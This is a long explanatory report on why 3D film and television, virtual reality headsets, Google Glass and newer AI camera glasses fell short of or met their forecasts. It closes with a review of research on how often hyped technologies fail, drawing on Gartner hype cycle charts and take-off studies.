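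In Belgium, the availability of 3D depended heavily on the cinema chain. *The movie experience as format* (Vanden Bossche and Bouwhuis, 2019) compares schedules for *Alita: Battle Angel*, a 3D film that Cameron produced. Ten days after it opened, 3D made up between 42 and 67 percent of daily showings at two cinemas owned by Kinepolis, the country's dominant chain. A cinema in Antwerp owned by the rival chain UGC had no 3D showings, and a UGC cinema in Brussels had one, against eight in 2D. UGC had few 3D screens, while Kinepolis had promoted 3D for years as its main premium format. Differences in taste between cities are unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, the data cover showings rather than ticket sales, so they don't show how many seats were empty.

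The same problem makes China hard to interpret. In 2017, cinemas outside the United States and Canada took about $7.1 billion from 3D, which was 24 percent of their total box office and twice the North American share. Much of the difference came from Asia. Between 2017 and 2021, the number of 3D screens rose from 51,661 to 84,393 in the Asia-Pacific region and fell from 16,978 to 14,706 in North America. By 2021, 3D screens made up 79 percent of digital screens in Asia-Pacific and 35 percent in North America. Hollywood also made 3D versions of some films for China, including *Lucy* (2014) and *Jason Bourne* (2016), that Americans saw only in 2D.

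Chinese enthusiasm for 3D, which observers often credit for all this, is probably part of the explanation, but China was also building cinemas quickly and equipping a high proportion of them for 3D, so audiences there were offered it far more often. According to Thompson, the 3D version of *Jason Bourne*, which has a lot of shaky camerawork, made quite a few Chinese viewers feel sick. Comparing how full the 2D and 3D showings of the same film were, at similar times and prices, would test preference much better than counting screens.

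### Does 3D make films better, or just make people ill?

When an object in a 3D film seems to float in front of the screen, the eyes turn inwards as if it were close, but their lenses must stay focused on the screen. Virtual reality headsets can cause a similar conflict.

Solimini (2013), in *Are There Side Effects to Watching 3D Movies?*, asked 497 Italian adults to see one 2D film and one 3D film in cinemas and fill in a standard 16-symptom questionnaire before and after each. He excluded people who felt unwell beforehand. After the 3D film, 54.8 percent scored at least 15, his threshold for some sickness, compared with 14.1 percent after the 2D film. With a stricter threshold of 20, the 3D figure was 38.1 percent. The symptoms were mild and usually went away when people took off the glasses. Some of the difference may come from the films themselves, because participants chose their own.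 In 3D, 80 percent saw the cartoon *Puss in Boots*, while the popular 2D choices were mostly live-action films for adults.

Other studies found smaller effects. *3D Cinema and Headache* (Braschinsky, Raidvee and colleagues, 2016) used questionnaires given to 6,000 cinemagoers in Estonia, of whom 1,293 replied. Headaches were 1.61 times as common among those who had seen a 3D film, though people with a headache may have been more likely to reply. *A survey of visually induced symptoms and associated factors in spectators* (Solimini, Mannocci and colleagues, 2012) had no 2D comparison. Of 907 people who had seen a 3D film, 60 percent recalled at least one symptom during it and 15 percent still had one two hours later. Tired eyes were the most common complaint.

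Expectations may cause some of the discomfort of watching 3D. In a laboratory furnished like a living room, 433 people aged 4 to 82 watched *Toy Story* on television. The 3D picture seemed to cause ill effects in about 14 percent of viewers, mainly headache and eyestrain. The researchers gave some people 3D glasses but showed them the 2D version without telling them. About 8 percent of viewers may have had symptoms caused by the glasses or by a belief that 3D would be unpleasant.

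Most experiments found that 3D didn't make films much more enjoyable, so there was little extra enjoyment to make up for the discomfort. The psychologist Mark Carrier and his colleagues had 400 students watch *Alice in Wonderland*, *Clash of the Titans* or *How to Train Your Dragon* in 2D or 3D. The 3D group did not feel more immersed, pay more attention, report stronger emotions or remember the film better, Live Science reported.

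*Testing the Effectiveness of 3D Film for Laboratory-Based Studies of Emotion* (Bride, Crowell and colleagues, 2014) used a tighter design. Each of the 408 adults watched two clips, each in both 2D and 3D, in random order, while sensors recorded heart activity and sweating. The clips were four or five minutes long and came from a horror film and three animated films. Both formats stirred emotion well, but 3D was no more effective than 2D, even for people who were anxious or liked thrills. The researchers used a 55-inch television, so the result may not hold for a cinema screen.

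Some studies found positive effects. In a laboratory study described by the British Psychological Society, Brendan Rooney and colleagues found that 3D made clips seem more real and raised viewers' heart rates. Viewers didn't enjoy the clips more in 3D, but the clips were disgusting, so enjoyment may have been the wrong measure. Rooney and Eilis Hennessy then questioned 225 people leaving a cinema after *Thor*. Those who had seen it in 3D found it more realistic and were less distracted, but were no more satisfied. The British Psychological Society points out that this was one film at one cinema, and that the studio had converted it to 3D after shooting. Other experiments have found that viewers enjoy sports and action scenes more in 3D.

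On average, people paid about $3 more for 3D and enjoyed the film about as much as in 2D, with a fair chance of sore eyes. That fits a boom driven by curiosity, in which many people try 3D once or twice and then go back to cheaper tickets. None of these experiments tested a film as carefully designed for 3D as *Avatar*, and such films may be worth the extra price.

### 3D television

Television manufacturers hoped to repeat the cinema boom at home. They launched 3D sets in 2010, but first-year sales were lower than predicted, according to Thompson. Worldwide shipments then rose from about 2 million sets in 2010 to about 41 million in 2012. By 2015 most new televisions could show 3D, as *Balance and coordination after viewing stereoscopic 3D television* noted.

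Those figures are weak evidence of how many people watched in 3D, because manufacturers built the feature into sets that people would have bought anyway, much as RCA sold quad records to Elvis fans with stereo players. Broadcasters needed people to watch in 3D, and some soon gave it up. The satellite company DirecTV had dropped 3D by 2012, and the sports network ESPN stopped showing it in 2013. Disney released *Frozen* on disc in America in 2014 without a 3D version. The major manufacturers stopped making 3D sets between 2014 and 2017.

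3D may have struggled in homes because people there talk, eat and look at other things, and everyone who wants to watch needs glasses, whereas a cinema audience sits still in the dark for two hours. Lasting harm to viewers was probably not the reason. Read, Godfrey and colleagues (2016), in *Viewing 3D TV over two months produces no discernible effects*, gave 28 households a new 3D or 2D television, tested all 116 members before and after, and detected no effect on balance, coordination or eyesight.

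### After the boom

The *Avatar* sequels still sell many 3D tickets. *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022) earned $2.3 billion worldwide. When *Avatar: Fire and Ash* opened in December 2025, 3D showings brought in 56 percent of its opening weekend revenue in the United States and Canada, according to Disney (2025). But the film opened to $88 million in North America and $345 million worldwide, down from $134 million and $434.5 million for the previous film, according to TheWrap's *‘Avatar: Fire and Ash’ Lifts Off* (2025).

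Cinemas had also given *Fire and Ash* only 25 percent of American showtimes on its opening weekend, compared with 45 percent for *The Way of Water*, according to the trade magazine Boxoffice Pro. Three other big films opened that weekend, and most chains concentrated *Fire and Ash* on their premium large screens. The Iron Mountain Daily News (2025) reported that Cameron had written two more sequels, but the studio had not yet approved them, and he said they depended on how well this one did. *Fire and Ash* cost at least $400 million to make, so few other directors could get the money to try something similar.

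Filmgoers are still willing to pay extra. In NPR's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026), the critic Bob Mondello reported that American cinemas were heading for their highest takings in a decade, with audiences paying top prices for IMAX and other premium formats. Disney will use Infinity Vision, its scheme for certifying and promoting premium formats, for *Avengers: Doomsday* in December 2026 because the film won't be on IMAX screens, according to *Disney's Infinity Vision Aims to Boost an Imax-Less 'Avengers Doomsday'* (Fuster, 2026). In 2019, *Avengers: Endgame* earned $212 million from IMAX screenings and more than $1 billion from 3D.

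## Did virtual reality and Google Glass fail, or were they early?

Headsets and smart glasses are a bigger commitment than the 3D glasses that cinemas lend out for a couple of hours, because people have to buy them, charge them and wear them at home or in front of strangers. Virtual reality and Google Glass both fell far short of their forecasts, and defenders of each have argued that the idea was good but came too soon. If they are right, people should buy the product once the hardware is good and cheap enough. That prediction has now had a fair test for virtual reality and is still being tested for glasses with cameras.

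### Arcade machines and the Virtual Boy

A virtual reality (VR) headset shows each eye a picture and redraws it as the wearer's head turns, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. In the early 1990s the British company Virtuality sold VR machines to arcades, where players wore heavy headsets and shot at one another in blocky scenes. A multiplayer system cost up to $73,000. Sega showed a home headset in 1993, with a planned price of about $200, but never sold it.

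Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a viewer on a tabletop stand that showed red-and-black 3D pictures, in the summer of 1995, at $180 in the United States. Nintendo marketed it as VR, but it barely qualified because it didn't track the player's head. The company had forecast sales of 3 million by March 1996, but it sold about 770,000 and dropped the product within a year. Virtuality became insolvent in 1997.

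There is a strong case that this wave of virtual reality was early. Computers of the time could not redraw a detailed scene fast enough to keep up with a moving head, and the headsets that came closest cost far more than a family would pay.

### Oculus and the forecasts for 2020

The second wave began in 2012, when the start-up Oculus raised $2.4 million from the public for a headset built around cheap smartphone parts. Facebook agreed to buy the company for $2 billion in 2014. Three major headsets went on sale in 2016: the Oculus Rift at $599, HTC's Vive at $799 and Sony's PlayStation VR at $399. Buyers also needed a powerful computer or, for Sony's headset, a games console.

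In late 2016 the market research company IDC forecast that yearly shipments of VR headsets and augmented reality (AR) headsets, which add images to the wearer's view of the real world, would reach 76 million by 2020. IDC later put 2020 shipments at fewer than 6 million. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast included holders that turned a phone into a headset. Samsung and Google had abandoned those by 2020, though their disappearance was part of the disappointment.

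Facebook removed the two most obvious obstacles to using virtual reality with the Quest 2, released in October 2020, which cost $299 and needed no computer. IDC counted 11.2 million headsets shipped in 2021, nearly twice as many as in 2020. Shipments fell to 8.8 million in 2022.

### The metaverse and Vision Pro

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the *metaverse*, a proposed network of shared virtual spaces where people would meet, work and shop. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. In early 2022 Gartner, the consultancy behind the hype cycle, predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day there.

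Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in the autumn of 2022, according to company documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. Gartner's prediction that a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, would use the metaverse is harder to score, because its idea of the metaverse did not require a headset. On a generous reading, the online game platform Roblox counts, but it had only about 150 million daily users in late 2025.

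Apple joined in February 2024 with the Vision Pro, a much sharper headset that cost $3,499. The Financial Times had reported in 2023 that Apple originally planned to make a million in the first year, then cut the plan to under 400,000 because the device was hard to manufacture. IDC's estimate for 2024 was about 390,000. By that estimate, Apple missed its first target by 61 percent and roughly met its second, so whether the headset fell short depends on which plan is used. MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees* (2026) relays a report that Apple laid off an entire team working on VR. According to *Vision Pro unter Ternus*, on the German site MacTechNews, the cuts went wider, sales had been far below expectations, and Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, had long been a sceptic.

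Two possible successors to the Apple Vision Pro also appear to be in trouble. Samsung's display division stopped developing a component for a cheaper model, according to a Korean trade report cited in *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped* (Mendes, 2026). Apple's next headset is on "life support" after the company scrapped four earlier designs, according to another report summarised in *Apple’s Next Vision Headset on ‘Life Support,’ Says Report* (Quintet, 2026). Apple has confirmed none of this.

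Meta has spent heavily on virtual reality without changing the outcome. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, had an operating loss of $4.5 billion in 2019, $10.2 billion in 2021 and $19.2 billion in 2025. Its losses from 2019 to 2025 total about $88 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 the division lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Meta's results. The same report gives Meta's forecast that the division will lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The total since 2019 should therefore exceed $100 billion by the end of 2026. Only part of that is due to VR, because the division also develops glasses and does long-term research.

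### Headset sales in 2026

Research companies define the market differently, but they agree that headset shipments are falling. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that shipments of VR headsets in the second quarter of 2026 were 18 percent lower than a year earlier. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports a fall of 37.6 percent for pure VR headsets and 22.3 percent for "mixed reality" headsets such as Meta's Quest 3, which can also show the wearer's surroundings.

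IDC nevertheless reports that the whole market grew by 5.1 percent, because its total includes lightweight display glasses, which are mostly used as a private screen for a phone or computer. Shipments of these glasses rose by 79.8 percent. The total therefore gives the false impression that VR was growing.

A third company, Omdia, which also counts headsets and display glasses together, found that shipments fell by 38.7 percent in the first half of 2026, to 1.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. Glasses rose from 10.2 to 25.8 percent of the total, so headset shipments must have fallen by about half, from roughly 2.8 million to 1.4 million.

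Omdia had forecast in June that 6.2 million units would ship in 2026, 12 percent fewer than in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). After such a weak first half, second-half shipments would have to rise about 9 percent from a year earlier to reach that number.

| Forecast | Year made | Outcome | Share of forecast reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo: 3 million Virtual Boys by March 1996 | 1994 | About 770,000 | 26% |
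| IDC: 76 million headsets shipped in 2020 | 2016 | Just under 6 million | 8% |
| Apple: 1 million Vision Pros in the first year (reported plan) | 2023 or earlier | About 390,000 | 39% |
| Omdia: 6.2 million headsets and display glasses in 2026 | 2026 | 1.9 million in the first half | Undecided |

Some of the latest fall in shipments has a temporary cause. Meta raised its headset prices in April to cover more expensive memory chips, and IDC also blames inflation in the United States. But shipments had peaked in 2021, long before the price rise. An Omdia analyst says in Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026) that Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei have all delayed or scaled back VR headsets in favour of glasses, so buyers will have fewer new models to choose from.

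Demand from businesses and governments is holding up better. Counterpoint Research says these buyers care less about price, and expects the Chinese robotics industry to buy more headsets to control robots remotely and record training data.

The VR slump could still turn out to be a saddle, the temporary dip that Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied. But the saddles they studied typically began when far more households owned the product than own a VR headset now, so the average recovery in their data is weak evidence about a product that dips so early.

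### How many owners keep using their headsets?

Headset sales overstate the audience for VR. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022, citing people familiar with the matter, that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. The Verge reported that in early 2023 Mark Rabkin, then Meta's vice president for VR, told employees that the company had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets but that the newest buyers were less keen than earlier ones.

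In a spring 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 percent owned a VR device, but only 4 percent of those owners used it every day and 14 percent every week. That is about 1 and 4 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. The internal reports come from anonymous sources, and both they and the survey predate the Quest 3. Still, both indicate that many people tried VR, enjoyed it enough to buy a headset, and then mostly stopped using it.

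### Does VR make people too sick to continue?

When a game moves the player through a scene while the player sits still, the eyes register motion that the inner ear does not, and many people feel ill. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues, 2020) pooled 55 articles with 3,016 participants. The articles used the same 16-symptom questionnaire that Solimini gave to Italian cinemagoers. The average score after VR was 28, and games scored highest, at 34. Solimini counted a film viewer as somewhat sick at 15. On average, 15.6 percent of participants dropped out, but the rate ranged from zero to 100 percent across experiments.

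That range shows how much depends on what people do in the headset. *Cybersickness in current-generation virtual reality head-mounted displays* (Caserman, Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2021) found that newer headsets caused significantly less sickness than older ones, although some symptoms were just as intense. These results come from laboratories, often from people with little experience of VR. Leaving a session early is also different from giving up a headset. Regular players can get used to the motion or choose games that avoid it, such as *Beat Saber*, one of the best-selling VR games, in which the player stays in one place.

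Sickness probably keeps a minority of people away from VR altogether and limits what the rest can comfortably do. It is a less convincing explanation for why many owners lost interest after months of use.

VR's defenders in the 1990s were right that the hardware wasn't ready, but hardware no longer explains why so few people use VR. Good headsets have been available for $299 since 2020, yet sales have shrunk since 2021. That is much better evidence of limited demand than anything from the 1990s.

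### Google Glass

Google Glass looked like a spectacle frame without lenses, with a tiny display above the right eye, a camera, a touchpad on the side and voice control. Google sold the "Explorer Edition" for $1,500, to developers and contest winners from April 2013 and to any American adult from May 2014. In April 2013, the research company IHS forecast that nearly 10 million pairs of smart glasses would ship between 2012 and 2016. Google never published sales figures for Glass, but it stopped selling the Explorer Edition in January 2015, so Glass cannot have come close to that number.

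The backlash against Google Glass began before most people had seen it. In March 2013 a Seattle bar announced a ban on Glass, partly as a publicity stunt. That June, privacy commissioners from several countries wrote to Google's chief executive to ask what the company would do with the data Glass collected. Casinos banned Glass, and in 2014 the American film industry told cinemas to make people put recording glasses away. In January 2014 federal agents questioned a man who had worn prescription Glass to a film in Ohio, and found that he had recorded nothing. Google refused to approve face recognition apps and published advice on how not to be a "Glasshole", the popular insult for rude users.

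Glass continued as a workplace product. Google announced an Enterprise Edition in 2017 for people who needed instructions while using both hands, and the second version cost $999 in 2019. Customers reported large savings, and the delivery company DHL said the glasses made its warehouse picking 15 percent more efficient, but these were the companies' own figures, and Google used them to sell the product. In March 2023 Google stopped selling the Enterprise Edition too.

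The Explorer Edition was a poor test of whether privacy concerns made Google Glass fail, though they are the usual explanation. The device cost $1,500, looked odd, had a short battery life and did little that a phone could not. Any of these problems could have stopped most people from buying it, even if nobody had objected to the camera.

### How people react to worn cameras

Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) found unease about AR glasses among bystanders. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, they held 12 sessions in cafés and interviewed 31 people about a pair in use near them. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras mentioned how subtle they were, how easily they could record, and how few people had them. Many wanted the wearer to ask permission.

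*The AT Effect* (Profita, Albaghli and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 1,200 people, found that respondents were more accepting of someone using a head-worn display in public if it helped the wearer with a disability. This could make current smart glasses more acceptable, since they can describe a scene to people with poor sight, but bystanders can't tell why a stranger is wearing them.

The usual remedy is a small light that shows when the camera is on. *Beyond LED Status Lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) argued that such lights aren't enough, because people overlook them, don't understand them or don't trust them. All three studies measured attitudes to devices that were rare at the time. People may object less as the glasses become familiar, or more as they learn what the cameras can do. In 2024, for example, two Harvard students connected a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face-search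 website and identified strangers on the street.

### Camera and AI glasses since 2023

Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, released the Ray-Ban Meta glasses in October 2023 at $299. They have a camera, speakers and microphones but no display. The wearer can take photos, listen to music, make calls and talk to an AI assistant, which since 2024 can also answer questions about what the camera sees.

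Sales have grown very quickly, though the counts differ.

| Research company | What it counts | Period | Shipments | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Smart glasses without a display | First quarter of 2026 | About 2.25 million | 167% |
| Omdia | AI glasses | First half of 2026 | 4.2 million | 127% |
| Counterpoint Research | AI glasses | First half of 2026 | Not stated | 263% |

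IDC's figures come from Ubrani (2026), in *Smart Glasses Surge*, which adds that the category shipped 2.7 million units in 2024. Omdia's are in EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), and Counterpoint's are in Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. The three research firms may disagree mostly about how many glasses shipped in early 2025, since a small base makes growth rates unstable. All of their figures support the claim that the market more than doubled. Meta sold 81.3 percent of the AI glasses in Omdia's count, so the growth is probably mostly in one company's products.

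Growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that wearables revenue rose 20 percent in the third quarter. According to EconoTimes, it rose from €402 million to €486 million, including sales of Nuance Audio, the company's hearing glasses. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, reported that sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. It also reported that EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved from its record, partly because investors worried about privacy and sales of smart glasses. One slow quarter doesn't show that demand has reached its limit, particularly as the previous year's sales were already high.

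Google has now returned to the product it abandoned. On November 12, 2026, it opened pre-orders for what it calls intelligent eyewear (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Samsung engineered the glasses, and the fashion brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames. The glasses start at $395 and have a 12-megapixel camera, no display, and a light on the front that shows when the wearer is recording.

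Google seems to have designed the assistant with the old complaints in mind, since it uses the camera only if the wearer explicitly tells it to look. In *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, Brown (2026) held up an object during a half-hour demonstration and asked what it was, but the assistant could not answer without that instruction. Brown thought the glasses polished and comfortable, but doubted that there was enough reason to buy them.

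### What changed between Glass and Ray-Ban Meta?

Ray-Ban Meta's obvious advantages over Glass were price and looks. It cost a fifth as much and looked like ordinary sunglasses. Ubrani credits Meta with making a device that people aren't afraid to be seen wearing. The Ray-Ban name and EssilorLuxottica's shops must have helped too.

Meta's first attempt shows that these advantages were not enough. Ray-Ban Stories, which Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched in 2021, also cost $299, carried the Ray-Ban name and looked like ordinary glasses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs and that fewer than 10 percent were in active monthly use. Snap's Spectacles, camera glasses released in 2016, cost only $130, but Snap wrote off about $40 million, largely because of unsold stock.

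| | Google Glass, 2013 | Ray-Ban Stories, 2021 | Ray-Ban Meta, 2023 | Google's glasses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $1,500 | $299 | $299 | $395 |
| Display | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frame | Google's own | Ray-Ban | Ray-Ban | Warby Parker, Gentle Monster |
| Can answer questions about what the wearer sees | No | No | Yes, from 2024 | Yes |
| Result | Withdrawn in 2015 | Few regular users | Millions sold | Too soon to tell |

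The difference between 2021 and 2023 must therefore lie largely in what the glasses could do. The second version had a better camera, better sound and a capable assistant. AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because EssilorLuxottica said that the new model outsold the old one within a few months, and for most of those months the assistant couldn't yet use the camera. Since Meta improved several things at once, we can't tell from sales figures how much each one contributed.

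In June 2026 Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched a $299 line called simply Meta Glasses, aimed at a broader audience, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026). Its sales should soon make it clearer how much the Ray-Ban name matters. If the new line sells as well as the Ray-Bans, the name mattered less than it seemed.

Objections to the camera persist. In October 2026 Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses at selected locations, including schools, beaches and health facilities, and Australia's government proposed limits on them in federal workplaces, EconoTimes reported. The European Data Protection Board recommended noticeable recording signals, since people nearby may not realise that ordinary-looking glasses are collecting data about them. Glass looked like a gadget, so bystanders knew to be careful, but the newer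 glasses sold partly because they look ordinary.

The political response to AI glasses is already more serious than the bar and cinema bans on Glass in 2013 and 2014, yet AI glasses have sold in the millions. A privacy backlash alone therefore probably did not stop Glass. It could still limit Glass's successors, especially if other governments copy Norway. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) reports that Meta has added an audio-only model, so the company seems to see some demand for a less intrusive product.

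### Is it the same technology?

The main feature of Google Glass was a display that kept information in view. According to Counterpoint figures cited in Horne, 96 percent of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had no display. These glasses are closer to headphones with a camera and an assistant. They count as a revival of Google Glass if it is defined as a hands-free wearable camera and computer, but not if it is defined as a display for the face.

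Glasses with displays are growing too, from a much smaller base. Counterpoint Research found that shipments of AR devices rose by 138 percent in the second quarter of 2026. About 60 percent of those were viewers for films and other media, which people can use sitting down in private. The other 40 percent, the true descendants of Glass, used a thin transparent lens that steers an image into the eye. Meta sells one, the Ray-Ban Display, and Google has shown prototypes but given no launch date. So the display in Glass may still be early, while the camera and voice control found buyers first.

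### Counting a case whose verdict changes

Someone who tried to label these technologies as stalled or not would have given different answers in different years.

| What the researcher counts | Verdict in 2015 | Verdict in 2020 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass, the consumer product | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |
| Smart glasses from any maker | Stalled | Stalled | Revived, final level unknown |
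| Virtual Boy | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |
| VR headsets from any maker | Revived, final level unknown | Stalled far below forecasts | Reversed from the 2021 peak |

The verdict on each single product is the same in every column, but the verdicts on the broad categories change. Of the two categories, one counts as stalled or reversed in 2015, both do in 2020, and only the other does in 2026, so the stall rate for these two alone would be 50 percent, then 100 percent, then 50 percent again. In a sample of 20 cases, each change of verdict would move the stall rate by 5 percentage points.

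A researcher who chooses what to count as one case after seeing the result could reach almost any conclusion. They could count Glass, Ray-Ban Stories and Spectacles as three failures or as early steps in one success. They could also call any failed technology early, since nobody can rule out a later revival. Oculus restarted interest in home VR 16 years after the Virtual Boy, and the first Ray-Ban Meta came out less than nine years after consumer sales of Glass ended.

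A more stable method is to score each forecast on the date it named and record any revival as a separate event. IHS's forecast for smart glasses missed in 2016 and IDC's forecast for VR missed in 2020, and later events can't change either result. Zuckerberg's hope that the metaverse would reach a billion people doesn't fall due until 2031, so it remains a censored case, however unlikely it looks. This method also separates a technology's fate from that of its first backers. Nintendo gained nothing from Oculus, and Meta made most of the sales when camera glasses finally sold in large numbers.

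## How often do hyped technologies of all kinds fail to spread?

Quadraphonic sound, 3D film, virtual reality and Google Glass are well known because they disappointed, so they can't show how often promoted technologies disappoint. Researchers have tried to measure that by tracking technologies through Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts, studying decades of sales figures for household products, or checking which old forecasts came true. The failure rates people cite range from nearly zero to 80 percent, mostly because people counted different things.

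### Following technologies through Gartner's charts

Every year Gartner publishes a hype cycle for emerging technologies, a chart that places each technology along a curve. The old charts are useful because Gartner's analysts chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. The charts include the failures, so survivorship bias is a smaller problem than in a list drawn up from memory.

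Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful retrospective on these charts, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It starts with the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had since become so common that people no longer remarked on it. Emergent computing had dropped out of public view. Speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready in 1995, took decades longer to mature.

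Mullany then reviewed all seventeen charts from 2000 to 2016, which covered over 200 technologies. Few of the technologies moved through a recognisable cycle, and Gartner had not identified most of the period's important technologies early on. A blog post, *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the curve because they remember old predictions as better than they were, and because successful technologies are easier to recall than failed ones.

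That finding is about the shape of the curve and doesn't give a failure rate, because a technology can depart from the hype cycle either by failing or by spreading steadily without ever going out of fashion.

The Economist extended the count in 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption, while many others became widely used without that cycle. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough of disillusionment did not recover.

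If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of all the technologies entered the trough, because four in ten of those that entered it recovered and those recoveries made up a fifth of the total (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). Three-fifths of that half, or 30 percent of the total, did not recover. The Economist's two figures don't show how many of the other half spread, so the overall failure rate could be as low as 30 percent, if all of them did, or as high as 80 percent, if none did. The top of that range is too high, since The Economist found plenty of steady successes.

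The inputs are rough. If the share that completed the cycle were 15 percent instead of 20, the lower bound would fall to about 23 percent, and if it were 25 percent, the bound would rise to about 38 percent. "Did not rise again" also means only that a technology had not risen again by 2024, and some of these technologies may still recover.

### How much can a dot on a chart tell anyone?

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and said its reports contained "incongruences". They suggested that researchers could look for the peak, disappointment and recovery of expectations within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle model.

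A technology's place on a Gartner chart, or its disappearance from it, depends partly on the company's editorial habits. In interviews, Gartner analysts said that each technology's dot has an owner and that dozens of analysts may argue over where it belongs. They draw on market forecasts, talks with sellers and clients, press coverage and even Google Trends, and one of them called the final position a "judgment call". One analyst said that technologies now stay on the chart for at most three years, to make room for new ones, so a technology that disappears may have failed or may only have reached that limit.

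Another analyst said that the team never moves a dot backwards, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake. Gartner has broken this rule at least once, when it moved two AI technologies back between 2023 and 2024. But an analyst who follows the rule can't record a relapse and can only leave the dot where it is or take it off the chart. When Gartner abruptly dropped "big data" from its chart in the mid-2010s, commentators wondered whether the technology had progressed more slowly than people expected, but they couldn't tell from the removal alone.

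The charts miss successes too. David Gerard, a systems administrator who writes critically about blockchain, points out that the smartphone first appeared on them in 2006, already past the Peak and on the Slope of Enlightenment. Gartner now tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone". A sample made up of every technology at the Peak therefore leaves out smartphones, one of the most successful media technologies ever sold, and overstates the failure rate.

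Gerard traces the curve to a 1992 trade magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. Fosdick had not measured this, and he did not assume that every technology would recover. Gartner has since added a label, "obsolete before plateau", for technologies it expects to fail or be overtaken. Because the label is a forecast, counting how often Gartner applies it would show how pessimistic its analysts are rather than what happened to the technologies.

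Gerard mainly objects to how people use the curve. Blockchain promoters cite it to argue that a slump is only a stage on the way to success, and they do so when they have the least evidence of recovery. The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough is somewhat more likely to stay there than to climb out, which supports his objection. He also says that most new technologies fail, but he gives no count.

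*Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, describes the evidence for hype cycles as mixed. In its model, people's expectations respond to how well a technology performs, and media attention amplifies them. Adoption then affects how much companies reinvest. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot, as they do in the hype cycle. These results show that such feedback could cause the pattern, but not how often it does.

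### Success rates without a source

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most go through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle before gaining wide acceptance. This is unreliable. The abstract of the study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), makes no such claim. The study used Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 to rank the technologies on them by six indices.

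The top ten included augmented reality, human augmentation, quantum computing and autonomous vehicles, few of which ordinary people were using in 2017. A high rank reflects a technology's standing on Gartner's charts, not how widely people use it.

The other, more precise claim comes from Dahlen (2025), *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, a blog post aimed at companies. Dahlen claims that 31 percent of technologies at the Peak eventually reach mainstream adoption, taking over seven years on average. The 31 percent figure is not absurd, because it is fairly close to The Economist's estimate that four in ten recover from the trough. But Dahlen gives no sample, dates or definition of "mainstream", so the agreement could be a coincidence, or both numbers could come from the same charts. Until someone can check the figure, it adds nothing to the evidence.

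### Household products and take-off

Marketing researchers have much better data, because they measure sales instead of expectations. *Will It Ever Fly?* examines when a new kind of household product takes off. Golder and Tellis couldn't identify that moment with a single growth rate, because a rise from 1,000 to 3,000 units is 200 percent growth but may mean very little, whereas a rise from 1 million to 1.5 million is 50 percent growth but may be a take-off. They set a threshold that falls as sales get larger, and defined take-off as the first year in which a product's growth crosses it. The rule identified the right year in over 90 percent of their categories.

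Sixteen kinds of product launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch on average, when the price had dropped to 63 percent of its original level and 1.7 percent of households owned the product. Products from before the war had taken 18 years. Many took off when the price came near $1,000, $500 or $100. *Global Takeoff of New Products* covers 16 products in 31 countries and confirms that the time to take-off has been getting shorter. It was shortest in Japan and Norway, and it differed between products for work and products for fun.

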